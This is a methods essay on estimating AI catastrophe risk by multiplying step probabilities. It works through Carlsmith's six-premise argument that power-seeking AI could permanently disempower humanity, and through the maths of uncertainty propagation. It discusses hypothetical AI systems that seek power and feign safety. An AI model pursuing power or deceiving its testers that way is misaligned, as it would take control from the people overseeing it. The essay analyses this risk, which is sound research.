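# Mixing measured and judged steps in chain estimates of AI catastrophe

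## What a chain estimate is and what its steps can rest on

A chain estimate is a probability calculated by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps, each on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened. Engineers have long used this method to judge the safety of nuclear plants, and researchers now use it to estimate how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe. A nuclear engineer can take many of the factors from records of pump and valve failures. For AI, some factors can draw on data, but others are one person's opinion. How reliable is an estimate that multiplies well-measured factors by guesses?

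The arithmetic comes from the chain rule of probability. The chance that three events all happen is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, times the chance of the third given both of the others. In symbols, with a vertical bar for "given":

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The chance of drawing three aces in a row from a full pack of 52 cards is 4/52 × 3/51 × 2/50, or 1 in 5,525. The second factor is 3/51 because the first draw leaves three aces among 51 cards. Multiplying the factors gives the exact probability, whether or not the events influence each other, as long as each factor takes account of everything before it. Any error in a chain estimate therefore comes from its factors, or from routes to the same event that the chain leaves out.

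Now suppose a stranger has promised a prize for three aces, and nobody knows whether he pays his debts. The chance of winning the prize is about 1 in 6,100 if we guess a 90 percent chance that he pays, and about 1 in 55,000 if we guess 10 percent. The three card factors are still exact. The draws are grounded steps, meaning that their numbers come from observations, a measured trend or a tested theory. The stranger's honesty is an opinion step, meaning that its number comes from somebody's judgement and no data or tested theory fixes it.

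Analysts accept this mixture because the alternative is to guess the probability of the whole scenario at once. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), a proposal to apply methods from older safety fields to AI, treats splitting a complex scenario into separate parts as a fundamental principle and calls for a written record of the evidence and assumptions behind each part. The nuclear industry uses event trees, which start from a mishap such as a loss of coolant and put a probability on every branch that could follow. A chain estimate is one path through such a tree. Assigning these probabilities is difficult for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that AI scenarios have become more sophisticated while methods for giving them probabilities remain limited.

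### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a much-discussed chain of this kind. Carlsmith estimated the probability that, by 2070, humanity permanently loses control to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. He broke the claim into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

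| Step, given all the earlier ones | Carlsmith's number | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
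| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 percent and calls it highly unstable. He treats it as a lower bound, since AI systems could take power without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such routes.

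In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall figure to more than 10 percent, without publishing new numbers for the premises. Making step 1 in the table a certainty would raise the product only to about 8 percent, so faster AI progress alone cannot account for the new figure. Either he also raised the probabilities of some later steps or he increased his allowance for other routes. In his November 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that the technology has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's future. That claim is broader than the 2070 chain, and he again gave no breakdown.

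The number of steps is a choice. In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument to three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again gets about 5 percent. He admits this is a weak check, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He still prefers a chain to a single total. Replying to critics under his forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), he explained that he wanted people to be able to disagree with him more precisely than phrases like "significant probability" allow.

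### Which steps data can inform

Measured trends bear most directly on step 1, which concerns what AI systems will be able to do and at what cost, but Carlsmith says his 65 percent for this step comes mainly from his own forecast. One input to that forecast was a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which starts from the computing power of the human brain, extrapolates from trends in machine learning, and gives more than 65 percent for "transformative" AI by 2070. Another was the forecasting platform Metaculus. The third was a 2017 survey of experts, whose median answer for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066 was above 30 percent or above 50 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Asked about the "full automation of labor" by the same year, the experts answered 3 or 10 percent. Carlsmith thought the survey's figures too inconsistent to deserve much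 weight. Of the three inputs, only Cotra's model extrapolates from measurements, since Metaculus and the survey both aggregate people's opinions.

Better measurements exist now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software and research tasks that a model can finish half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that this length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold per year. METR's earlier set of tasks gave 165 days for the same period, so a measured trend can also shift when the tasks used to measure it change. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were still rising fast and were becoming harder to measure. This is far more evidence about step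 1 than Carlsmith had in 2021, but it does not produce a percentage by itself. Someone still has to decide what task length would amount to outperforming the best humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

There is less evidence for the later steps. Carlsmith assigned 80 percent to step 2 because he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks, though he allowed that collections of specialised systems might do the work instead. He found step 3 hard to think about at all. A system might pretend to be safe, but he considered that a fairly specific behaviour and expected ordinary testing to expose many other problems. For step 4, he weighed everyone's strong motives to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake against the number of actors involved and how much their caution varies. For step 5, his main point was that disempowering everyone is far more extreme than causing damage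 on the scale of six Hurricane Katrinas.

These are arguments, and data could bear on some of them. Sales figures for AI agents are relevant to step 2, and laboratory tests for deceptive behaviour are relevant to step 3. But no observation so far determines the probability of either, and steps 4 and 5 concern a conflict that has never taken place. Step 6, whether a future without human control would be a catastrophe, is partly a question of value, which no measurement could settle, and Carlsmith says he had not thought about it very much. Trends can therefore substantially inform one step of his chain, and the other five rest mainly on judgement.

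Some chains have no measured steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability of AI catastrophe into four components and describes the values it gives them as rough guesses, loosely linked to what various experts have said. A person's probability of such a catastrophe is informally called their "p(doom)", and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating it.

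### Three grounds for a probability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a useful classification for deciding whether a step is grounded. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic.

An inductive estimate comes from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's accident risk from the records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The analyst still has to judge which drivers count as similar. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of dataset might change the estimate by about 20 percent, which insurers can tolerate.

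A deductive estimate follows from a trusted model of how things work. Their example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which the detective puts his chance of catching a burglar at exactly two-thirds. He can be this precise because he has worked out that the burglar is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel, and the only unknown is which bust holds it. The three aces are also a deductive case.

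An estimate can rest on both grounds at once. Astronomers have records of thousands of small asteroid strikes, and can extrapolate from their frequency to that of a strike big enough to end civilisation, which nobody has observed. Physics and data from nuclear weapons tests then indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. So a probability can be well grounded even for an event without precedent. This works for asteroids because the estimate concerns a physical system. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the method carries over to AI, where the unknowns concern technology and governance. They consider brain-based forecasts of computing needs, a group that includes Cotra's model, far more tenuous than anything in the asteroid calculation, and point out that such forecasts do not address loss of control.

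The remaining kind of estimate is subjective, a forecaster's judgement without a reference class or a model behind it. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together AI experts and forecasters with strong records on other questions, and had them argue for months. At the end, the median AI expert put the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor found almost no quantitative models in the written rationales, least of all for what happens once powerful AI exists, which is the subject of steps 3 to 5 in Carlsmith's chain.

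Subjective probabilities can be meaningful. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that risk analysts use them because frequencies in a sample cannot express what an assessor does not know. Analysts usually make such a number clear by comparing it with a familiar gamble. Someone who gives step 5 a probability of 40 percent would be equally willing to bet on it or on drawing a red ball from an urn with 40 red balls in 100. This comparison clarifies the opinion but does not show that it is right, and another person who considers the same arguments can prefer one bet to the other.

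### What "reliable" can mean

People who disagree about whether a chain estimate is reliable often mean different things by "reliable". Some mean that the estimate has a narrow spread, with its plausible values close together. Others mean that estimates like it are well calibrated, so that events given a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Still others mean that independent analysts working from the same material would arrive at the same number.

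Calibration is a property of a long series of forecasts, so a single probability cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of days in some town. One forecaster says 30 percent every morning. Another, who has a weather radar, says 90 percent on a quarter of the days and 10 percent on the rest, and it rains on 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, yet they never give the same probability for the same day.

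Estimates can also agree without being calibrated. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked several hundred language models a question from a 2023 expert survey, five times at each available setting, and analysed the answers of 241. At 72 percent of the settings, a model named the same main cause of catastrophe in all five runs. Anyone who repeats the exercise will probably get similar results. But the models learned from overlapping text, which presumably included human estimates of the same risk, so their agreement is weak evidence that 10 percent is correct.

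Grounded steps tend to be reproducible, because a method replaces much of what a person would otherwise judge by feel. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carrying through more of the uncertainty, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. The results of opinion steps depend on who is asked. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3 percent, while other reviewers' estimates differed by about six orders of magnitude, according to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*.

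Calibration is the hardest of the three to establish, and for rare events it may be impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters and a set of events whose probabilities are evenly distributed from 0 to 1. One forecaster always knows and reports the true probability. The other does the same but never reports less than 1 percent, and so exaggerates every risk below that, some of them enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before the first forecaster reliably scored better than the second.

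The two forecasters differ only on events with a true probability under 1 percent, which make up one event in a hundred. On those events, their logarithmic scores, a common measure of forecast accuracy, differ by only about 0.01 on average. Over all events the gap is therefore about 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, and distinguishing it from luck takes roughly 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million, forecasts. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it takes about a trillion. No forecaster has a record that long, so we cannot tell from a good record on everyday questions whether someone's 1 percent should have been one in a million.

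Splitting the event into steps avoids part of this problem. Carlsmith's six probabilities lie between 40 and 95 percent, a range in which a few hundred forecasts can reveal that a judge is badly calibrated. But we don't have a few hundred comparable cases. Each of his steps can happen only once, and step 5 can be scored only if the first four have already come true.

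## How uncertainty passes through a product

An analyst can calculate how wide a chain estimate's plausible range is from the uncertainty of each step alone, even though nobody can test the calibration of a chain whose steps happen at most once. The calculation shows how much good measurements of some steps can narrow an estimate that also contains guesses.

When Carlsmith used low-end values for all six premises, his product fell to about 1 percent, and when he used high-end values, it rose to about 40 percent. Neither result requires an extreme view of any one premise. For example, six equal probabilities multiply to about 1 percent if each is 46 percent, 5 percent if each is 61 percent, and 40 percent if each is 86 percent.

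Those two extremes assume that Carlsmith errs in the same direction on all six premises. If his errors are independent, some cancel and the plausible range is narrower. He got a slightly narrower range when he drew values for the premises at random, although he cautioned that this left out some correlations.

### Why squared log spreads add

Take a chain with two grounded steps and two opinion steps:

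| Step | Median | Log spread | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.51 to 0.71 |
| Grounded | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.68 to 0.94 |
| Opinion | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.03 to 0.37 |
| Opinion | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.04 to 0.56 |

The median is the value the analyst thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. The log spread is the standard deviation of the number's natural logarithm, and it measures uncertainty as a proportion. A log spread of 0.1 means roughly plus or minus 10 percent, while at 0.8 the true value could easily be about twice or half the median.

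The ranges in the last column assume a lognormal distribution, which means the logarithm follows a normal distribution. Ninety percent of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean. With a log spread of 0.8, the range runs from the median divided by 3.7 to the median multiplied by 3.7, because e^(1.645 × 0.8) is about 3.7.

The four medians multiply to 0.0072, or 0.72 percent. To find the uncertainty of that product, take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

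ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄

Suppose the logarithm of one step is off by a and the logarithm of another is off by b. Their sum is off by a + b, and the square of that error is a² + b² + 2ab. If the two errors are unrelated, the term 2ab is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and it averages zero. Only the squares remain, so the squared log spreads of the steps add up to the squared log spread of the product:

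0.1² + 0.1² + 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.30

The log spread of the whole chain is the square root of 1.30, or 1.14. Since e^(1.645 × 1.14) is about 6.5, the 90 percent range extends by that factor either way, from 0.11 to 4.7 percent. Setting all four steps to the low end of their ranges would give 0.04 percent, and setting them all to the high end would give 14 percent, a factor of 19 either way. Adding squares works for distributions of any shape, and the lognormal assumption matters only for converting the total into a 90 percent range.

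The rule requires only that the analyst's errors be independent, meaning that overestimating one factor makes overestimating another neither more nor less likely. The events may still influence each other strongly, since each factor in a chain already assumes that the earlier steps have happened. One person's opinions can easily break this condition, and errors in the same direction widen the range from a factor of 6.5 towards 19. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events.

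### The exact rule without logarithms

Many engineers express uncertainty as the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Combining uncertainty components*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the rule that when uncorrelated quantities are multiplied, the squared CV of the product is approximately the sum of their squared CVs. This works when every error is small, as when a laboratory knows a length to within 1 percent. A guess that could be wrong by a factor of two needs a more accurate rule.

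Goodman (1961), in *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products*, gives a formula for any number of independent factors that holds however large the errors are:

1 + CV² of the product = (1 + CV₁²) × (1 + CV₂²) × (1 + CV₃²) × …

For any quantity, the mean of its square equals its squared mean times (1 + CV²). When factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, and the same holds for their squares. Dividing the product's mean square by its squared mean therefore shows that (1 + CV²) for the product equals the factors' (1 + CV²) terms multiplied together.

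With two factors, multiplying out the brackets gives CV₁² + CV₂² + CV₁²CV₂². The approximate rule drops the last term. For two steps with a CV of 10 percent, that term is 0.0001, which is negligible. The opinion steps in the example have CVs of about 95 percent, so the term is about 0.8, almost as large as either of the others. For the whole chain, the approximate rule gives a CV of 1.35, while the exact rule gives 1.63. The standard deviation is thus well above the mean, and the mean is higher than the median of 0.72 percent because the distribution has a long upper tail.

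For lognormal steps, the exact rule and the log rule are the same calculation, because 1 + CV² equals e raised to the squared log spread, and multiplying such terms adds their exponents. In the example, e^1.30 is 3.67, and subtracting 1 and taking the square root gives the same CV of 1.63. Goodman's formula also works for other distributions, which is useful for steps whose probabilities are close to 1.

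### Which step decides the spread

Raising any factor by 1 percent of its value raises the product by 1 percent. The product goes from 0.0072 to 0.007272 whether the 0.6 step becomes 0.606 or the 0.1 step becomes 0.101. In a pure product, each step's contribution to the spread therefore depends only on its own proportional uncertainty.

Percentage points can mislead here because the same change affects the product more when a step's probability is small. Adding one percentage point to the 0.8 step raises the product by 1.25 percent, but adding one to the 0.1 step raises it by 10 percent. Someone who feels "sure to within five points" about both steps therefore has a much less precise estimate of the 0.1 step, even though the 0.8 estimate is fairly precise.

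A step's variance share is its squared log spread divided by the total for all steps. In the example, each opinion step has a share of 0.64/1.30, or 49 percent, and each grounded step has less than 1 percent. The idea comes from engineering. In *A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance for Use in Fault Tree System Analysis*, Iman and Hora (1990) studied fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. One of their measures of an event's importance is how much the variance of the final frequency would be expected to fall if the uncertainty about that event were resolved. Another uses the logarithm of the frequency instead.

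The logarithmic version suits a chain because the shares of independent steps add up to 100 percent. On the ordinary scale, resolving one opinion step in the example would be expected to remove 34 percent of the variance, and resolving one grounded step would be expected to remove 0.4 percent. The figures for all four steps add up to only 68 percent. The rest comes from errors in different steps multiplying each other, so it can't be assigned to any single step.

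Better information therefore has very different effects depending on where it arrives:

| State of knowledge | Total log spread | Range either way | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1.14 | 6.5 times | 0.11 to 4.7% |
| Both grounded steps known perfectly | 1.13 | 6.4 times | 0.11 to 4.6% |
| One opinion step improved to a log spread of 0.1 | 0.82 | 3.8 times | 0.19 to 2.8% |
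| Both opinion steps improved to 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.4 times | 0.52 to 1.0% |

Eliminating the uncertainty in the two measured steps would barely narrow this estimate. Improving one of the judged steps would narrow it much more, but the range would still be a factor of nearly four either way because the other judged step remains uncertain. The medians stay fixed in this table to isolate the change in width, though real evidence would probably move them too.

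Variance is the square of the log spread, so the largest uncertainties dominate. A judged step with a log spread of 0.8 contributes as much variance as 64 measured steps with a log spread of 0.1. But the most uncertain step largely determines the total spread only when it is much more uncertain than the others, because moderate uncertainties add up. Four steps with a log spread of 0.4 contribute as much variance as one with 0.8.

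Unlikely steps also take more data to measure. If an event happens in a fraction p of n independent cases, the CV of the observed frequency is roughly the square root of (1 − p)/(np). Getting this down to 10 percent takes about 25 cases for the 0.8 step, 67 for the 0.6 step, 570 for the 0.15 step and 900 for the 0.1 step. Maintenance records can supply 900 tests of a valve, but nobody will ever have records of that many comparable conflicts between humanity and AI systems.

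Steps no longer have equal leverage when several routes lead to the same event. Freeman (2019), in *Fault Tree Uncertainty Analysis*, analyzed a safety interlock meant to prevent an uncontrolled release from a storage tank. The interlock fails if its electronic controller fails or if both components fail in any one of ten pairs. Its three flow transmitters, which had very uncertain failure rates and appeared in three of the ten pairs, contributed almost two-thirds of the variance. An analyst who adds up several chains must therefore consider both how uncertain each step is and how much of the total passes through it.

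### Steps close to 1

A step based only on opinion can add very little uncertainty. Suppose someone is confident that a probability lies between 0.9 and 1 but has no idea where. The largest log spread within those limits is about 0.05, half that of the grounded steps in the example. Adding this opinion as a fifth step would leave the total log spread at 1.14.

A step near 1 contributes a small share of the variance only if we judge that values far below 1 can be ruled out. Carlsmith gives 95 percent to his last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. If the true figure is at least 90 percent, a more careful answer could lower his total by only about a twentieth. But that lower limit is also an opinion, and four reviewers of his report gave the premise between 50 and 80 percent. At 50 percent, his total would drop from 5.1 percent to 2.7 percent.

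An analyst who only wants to know how much AI raises a risk can skip steps that are already very likely. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate how much AI assistance raises the risk of cyberattacks. They start with the probability of each step of an attack without AI, then ask experts how it would change if the attackers had an AI model of a given ability. They don't ask this about steps that already exceed 85 percent, because even perfect AI assistance could raise such a step only to 1, which would increase the product by at most 18 percent. If the starting estimate is too high, the possible increase could be larger.

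Lognormal distributions work badly for these steps because they allow values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. One with a median of 0.9 and a log spread of 0.3 puts 36 percent of its weight above 1. The problem is slight in the four-step example, where the 0.8 step has about a 1 percent chance of exceeding 1. It would be serious for a vague opinion centred on 65 percent, the figure Carlsmith gave for his first and fourth premises.

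Murray and colleagues use beta distributions instead, partly because these cannot go below 0 or above 1. A beta distribution can be heavily skewed in either direction, and its width can represent an amount of evidence. If its mean is m and the evidence is equivalent to n observed cases, its squared CV is (1 − m)/(m(n + 1)). Evidence equivalent to ten cases gives a CV of 7 percent for a step with a mean of 0.95, but 90 percent, about 13 times as much, for a step with a mean of 0.1. If all the steps in a chain have equally good support, the least likely steps therefore contribute most to the spread.

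Goodman's formula combines the means and CVs of such steps exactly. It does not give the percentiles, so Murray and colleagues use a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each step from that step's distribution, calculates the result and repeats this many times. The spread of the results represents the uncertainty in the estimate.

The limit at 1 also explains why measuring the likelier steps narrows the range so little in the example. Suppose the 0.6 step had been a guess, with every value from 0.2 to 1 equally plausible, and the 0.8 step a guess anywhere from 0.6 to 1. Even with guesses this vague, the whole chain would be uncertain by a factor of only about 7.5 either way. Measuring both steps carefully reduces that factor to 6.5.

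### Opinions without error bars

Measurements usually come with a margin of error, while opinions are often given as single numbers. An analyst who enters both as given gets a misleadingly precise result. In the example, if 0.1 and 0.15 are treated as exact, only the two grounded steps contribute any spread. The total log spread is then 0.14, and the 90 percent range runs from 0.57 to 0.91 percent instead of from 0.11 to 4.7 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs leave out more than 98 percent of the variance.

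An input's share of the variance can be zero because its value is certain or because the analyst didn't consider its uncertainty. Freeman treated the failure probability of his interlock's electronic controller as a constant 0.005, so it contributed nothing to the variance even though it made up about a third of the total failure probability. If he had given it a standard deviation of half its value, it would have contributed more than 40 percent of the variance, a larger share than the three flow transmitters combined.

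Using single numbers instead of ranges can also change the conclusion. The target was for the interlock to fail in at most 1 percent of the cases where it was needed. Using the most likely failure rate for each component gave 0.75 percent, well within the target. Freeman then used the average of each component's plausible failure rates, which was higher because the rates could be far above their most likely values. This raised the figure to 1.47 percent, and he put the chance that the interlock met its target at about 5 percent.

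Omitting possibilities has the same effect as omitting error bars. Models of this kind normally include a "leak" term for routes to the event that nobody has described. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, which treats the opinion that there are no other routes as an exact number. They also acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk where rare, extreme outcomes matter most, because their experts' ranges cover uncertainty about an average but not the full variation between cases.

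Giving every opinion a range is better, but someone then has to choose its width. If the two opinion steps in the example had log spreads of 0.4, the whole estimate would be uncertain by a factor of 2.6 either way. With log spreads of 1, the factor would be about 10, even with the same data on the grounded steps. The width of the final range therefore depends almost entirely on the spreads chosen for the two opinion steps, which are themselves guesses. Carlsmith reports, with unusual frankness, that his central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind. If that were a 90 percent range, the log spread for the whole chain would be 0.7.

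### The ceiling that one step provides

A well-measured step still sets an upper limit on the whole estimate. Every factor in a chain is at most 1, so the product cannot exceed any of its factors. If observations fix one step at 0.02, the chain cannot give more than 2 percent, even if the other numbers are guesses that are all wrong in the same direction. If the measurement only establishes that the step lies between 0.01 and 0.03, the limit is 3 percent.

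The lower the ceiling, the more useful it is. The grounded steps in the example multiply to 0.48, so the chain cannot exceed 48 percent. Since the 90 percent range ends at 4.7 percent, this limit excludes almost nothing the analyst considered plausible. A grounded step of 0.02 in the same chain would matter far more, because it would limit the chain to at most 2 percent even for a reader who rejected both opinions.

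The ceiling covers only the route that the chain describes. If the allowance for other routes were as large as Carlsmith's, a ceiling of 2 percent would become 3 or 4 percent. The ceiling also doesn't limit quantities other than probabilities. In the method of Murray and colleagues, the expected harm also depends on the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes and the damage per success. A success rate of 2 percent still means 20 expected successes in a thousand attempts. Murray and colleagues suspect that early research will gain more from better estimates of such quantities than of probabilities, because these quantities have no upper limit.

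High probabilities for some steps do not set a lower limit on the product. Suppose five steps of a six-step chain are each known to have a probability of 99 percent and the sixth is completely unknown. The product can be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent. It has a lower limit above zero only if every step has one. If all six steps are at least 90 percent, for example, the product is at least 53 percent. One good measurement can therefore show that a catastrophe by a particular route is unlikely, but not that it is likely.

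This asymmetry is awkward for AI because the step with the best data concerns what AI systems will be able to do, and rapid progress is pushing its probability towards 1, where it no longer lowers the product. If Carlsmith's first premise were certain, his total would rise only from 5.1 to 7.9 percent. It would rise to 12.8 percent if either the third or the fifth were certain, but those premises have much less evidence behind them.

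The original 5.1 percent already allowed for the first premise coming true. It averages a 65 percent chance that the premise is true, which leaves 7.9 percent, and a 35 percent chance that it is false, which leaves zero. Once the premise, the best-measured part of the chain, comes true, its share of the variance is zero, and any disagreement about the remaining 7.9 percent must be about the other five steps. That disagreement may even grow in percentage points. If the other five steps together are uncertain by a factor of three either way, the final estimate ranges from 1.7 to 15 percent while the first premise stands at 65 percent, and from 2.6 to 24 percent once it is certain.

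## When steps depend on each other or share an error

The calculations so far assumed that every number in the chain estimates the probability needed at that step and that the analyst's errors in different steps are unrelated. Both assumptions can easily fail in a chain about AI, and measuring some steps well does not prevent either failure.

### A precise number for the wrong question

Each factor must be the probability of its step given that the earlier steps have happened, so a grounded number can be exact and still be wrong there. In the card example, using the full-pack figure of 4/52 for all three draws gives 1 in 2,197 instead of 1 in 5,525, about 2.5 times the correct probability.

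With AI, the earlier steps change what we know about the world we are in. Suppose that AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability, and that a dangerous capability and the harm it could do are both more likely if progress is fast:

| World | Capability arrives | Harm, given capability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Slow progress | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
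| Average | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.155 |

Multiplying the two averages, 0.65 and 0.2, gives 13 percent. The correct answer is 15.5 percent, the average of 27 percent for fast progress and 4 percent for slow progress. The 0.2 is too low because it weights fast and slow progress equally, even though fast progress is more likely once the capability has arrived. Out of 100 cases, the capability arrives in 45 with fast progress and in 20 with slow progress. Given that the capability has arrived, the chance that progress is fast is therefore 45/65, or 69 percent, and the probability for the second step is 0.69 × 0.3 + 0.31 × 0.1, or 0.24.

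The missing 2.5 percentage points are the covariance of the two probabilities, which measures how much they rise and fall together across worlds. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. In the fast world, the first probability is 0.25 above its average and the second is 0.1 above. In the slow world, both are below average by the same amounts, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025.

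The correction can also lower the estimate. If harm had a probability of 0.1 in the fast world and 0.3 in the slow one, the correct answer would be 10.5 percent, and multiplying the averages would overstate the risk. Careless conditioning makes a chain estimate too low only when the same circumstances make several of its steps more likely.

When steps depend on each other or share an error, the mistake from multiplying their average probabilities grows with the length of the chain. For example, a third step, that nobody manages to contain the harm, might have a probability of 0.8 if progress is fast and 0.4 if it is slow. The averages then multiply to 7.8 percent, but the correct answer is 11.6 percent. That estimate is 33 percent too low, compared with 16 percent too low for two steps. The third step should be 0.75 instead of 0.6, because once the capability has arrived and done harm, the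 chance that progress is fast is 87 percent.

An analyst who used the 0.2 would still have the wrong factor even if a thousand observations confirmed it as the average over both worlds. Measurements of real AI systems can mislead in the same way. A laboratory can measure precisely how often safety training fails on current models, but Carlsmith's third premise concerns systems that outperform the best humans, in a world with strong incentives to build them.

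### Correlated errors widen the range

Proper conditioning corrects the central estimate. The width of the range also depends on whether the analyst's errors tend to go together. The term 2ab, which dropped out of the four-step example, averages twice the correlation of two errors times the product of their log spreads. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two opinion steps, the squared log spread of the whole chain becomes:

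0.1² + 0.1² + 0.8² + 0.8² + (2 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 1.94

| Correlation between the opinion steps | Total log spread | Range either way | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.81 | 3.8 times | 0.19 to 2.7% |
| 0 | 1.14 | 6.5 times | 0.11 to 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 10 times | 0.07 to 7.1% |
| 1 | 1.61 | 14 times | 0.05 to 10% |

A negative correlation can arise when someone starts from a total that feels right and adjusts the steps to fit it, lowering one whenever they raise another. The narrow range in the first row would then be misleading, because the calculation leaves out their doubt about the total.

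Correlation matters little between well-measured steps. Even if the errors in the two grounded steps were identical, their covariance would add only 0.02 to the sum. But correlation between the opinion steps makes grounding one of them more valuable. If an independent measurement reduced the log spread of one opinion step to 0.1, the range would shrink from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3.8, because the measurement would remove the covariance as well as reduce the step's own variance.

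Correlated errors between steps add more uncertainty to long chains than to short ones. If n steps each have a log spread of s and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the squared log spread of the product is n × s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). For six steps with a correlation of 0.5, that is 3.5 times the squared log spread for six independent steps.

Carlsmith discussed what might link his own premises in his reply to Nate Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He suggested a fast or concentrated take-off in AI abilities, a general incompetence of civilisation, and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky is right about things in general. Yudkowsky, who has long warned of AI catastrophe, co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares works. Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of making AI safe in itself has much to do with when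 advanced AI arrives or how well society responds. For those steps, he thought the best candidates for a link were about whose views are right.

He was also considering a higher number for premise 5, full disempowerment, because disempowerment may be likely in a world where AI has already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Raising that number from 40 to 60 percent, for example, would take his total from 5.1 to 7.7 percent.

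### Errors that all point the same way

Correlation widens the range around the median without moving it, but a consistent bias moves the median itself. If an analyst puts four opinion steps 20 percent too low, the product is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent, of what it should be. With six such steps, it is 26 percent. For example, if the right value for each of four steps is 0.5 and the analyst says 0.4, few readers would object to any one of those numbers, but the product is 2.6 percent instead of 6.25 percent.

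Adding grounded steps doesn't correct this error, because an accurate factor scales the biased estimate and the right answer equally. The estimate is still 41 percent of what it should be. Averaging many people's opinions doesn't help either if they all share the same bias. Overestimates also compound. Four steps that are each 20 percent too high roughly double the product, although a low grounded step limits how high the final estimate can go.

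A single flaw in the reasoning can also invalidate every step at once. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a risk is really giving its probability on the assumption that the argument is watertight. The theory, the model or the arithmetic might be wrong. They used safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. The full probability has two parts:

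P(event) = P(event | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(event | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The four-step chain gives 0.72 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the whole argument is flawed, and the event would then have a 10 percent probability, the total is 1.6 percent. More than half of that total comes from the possibility of a flaw, and better measurements within the chain would not reduce that part.

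### The multiple-stage fallacy

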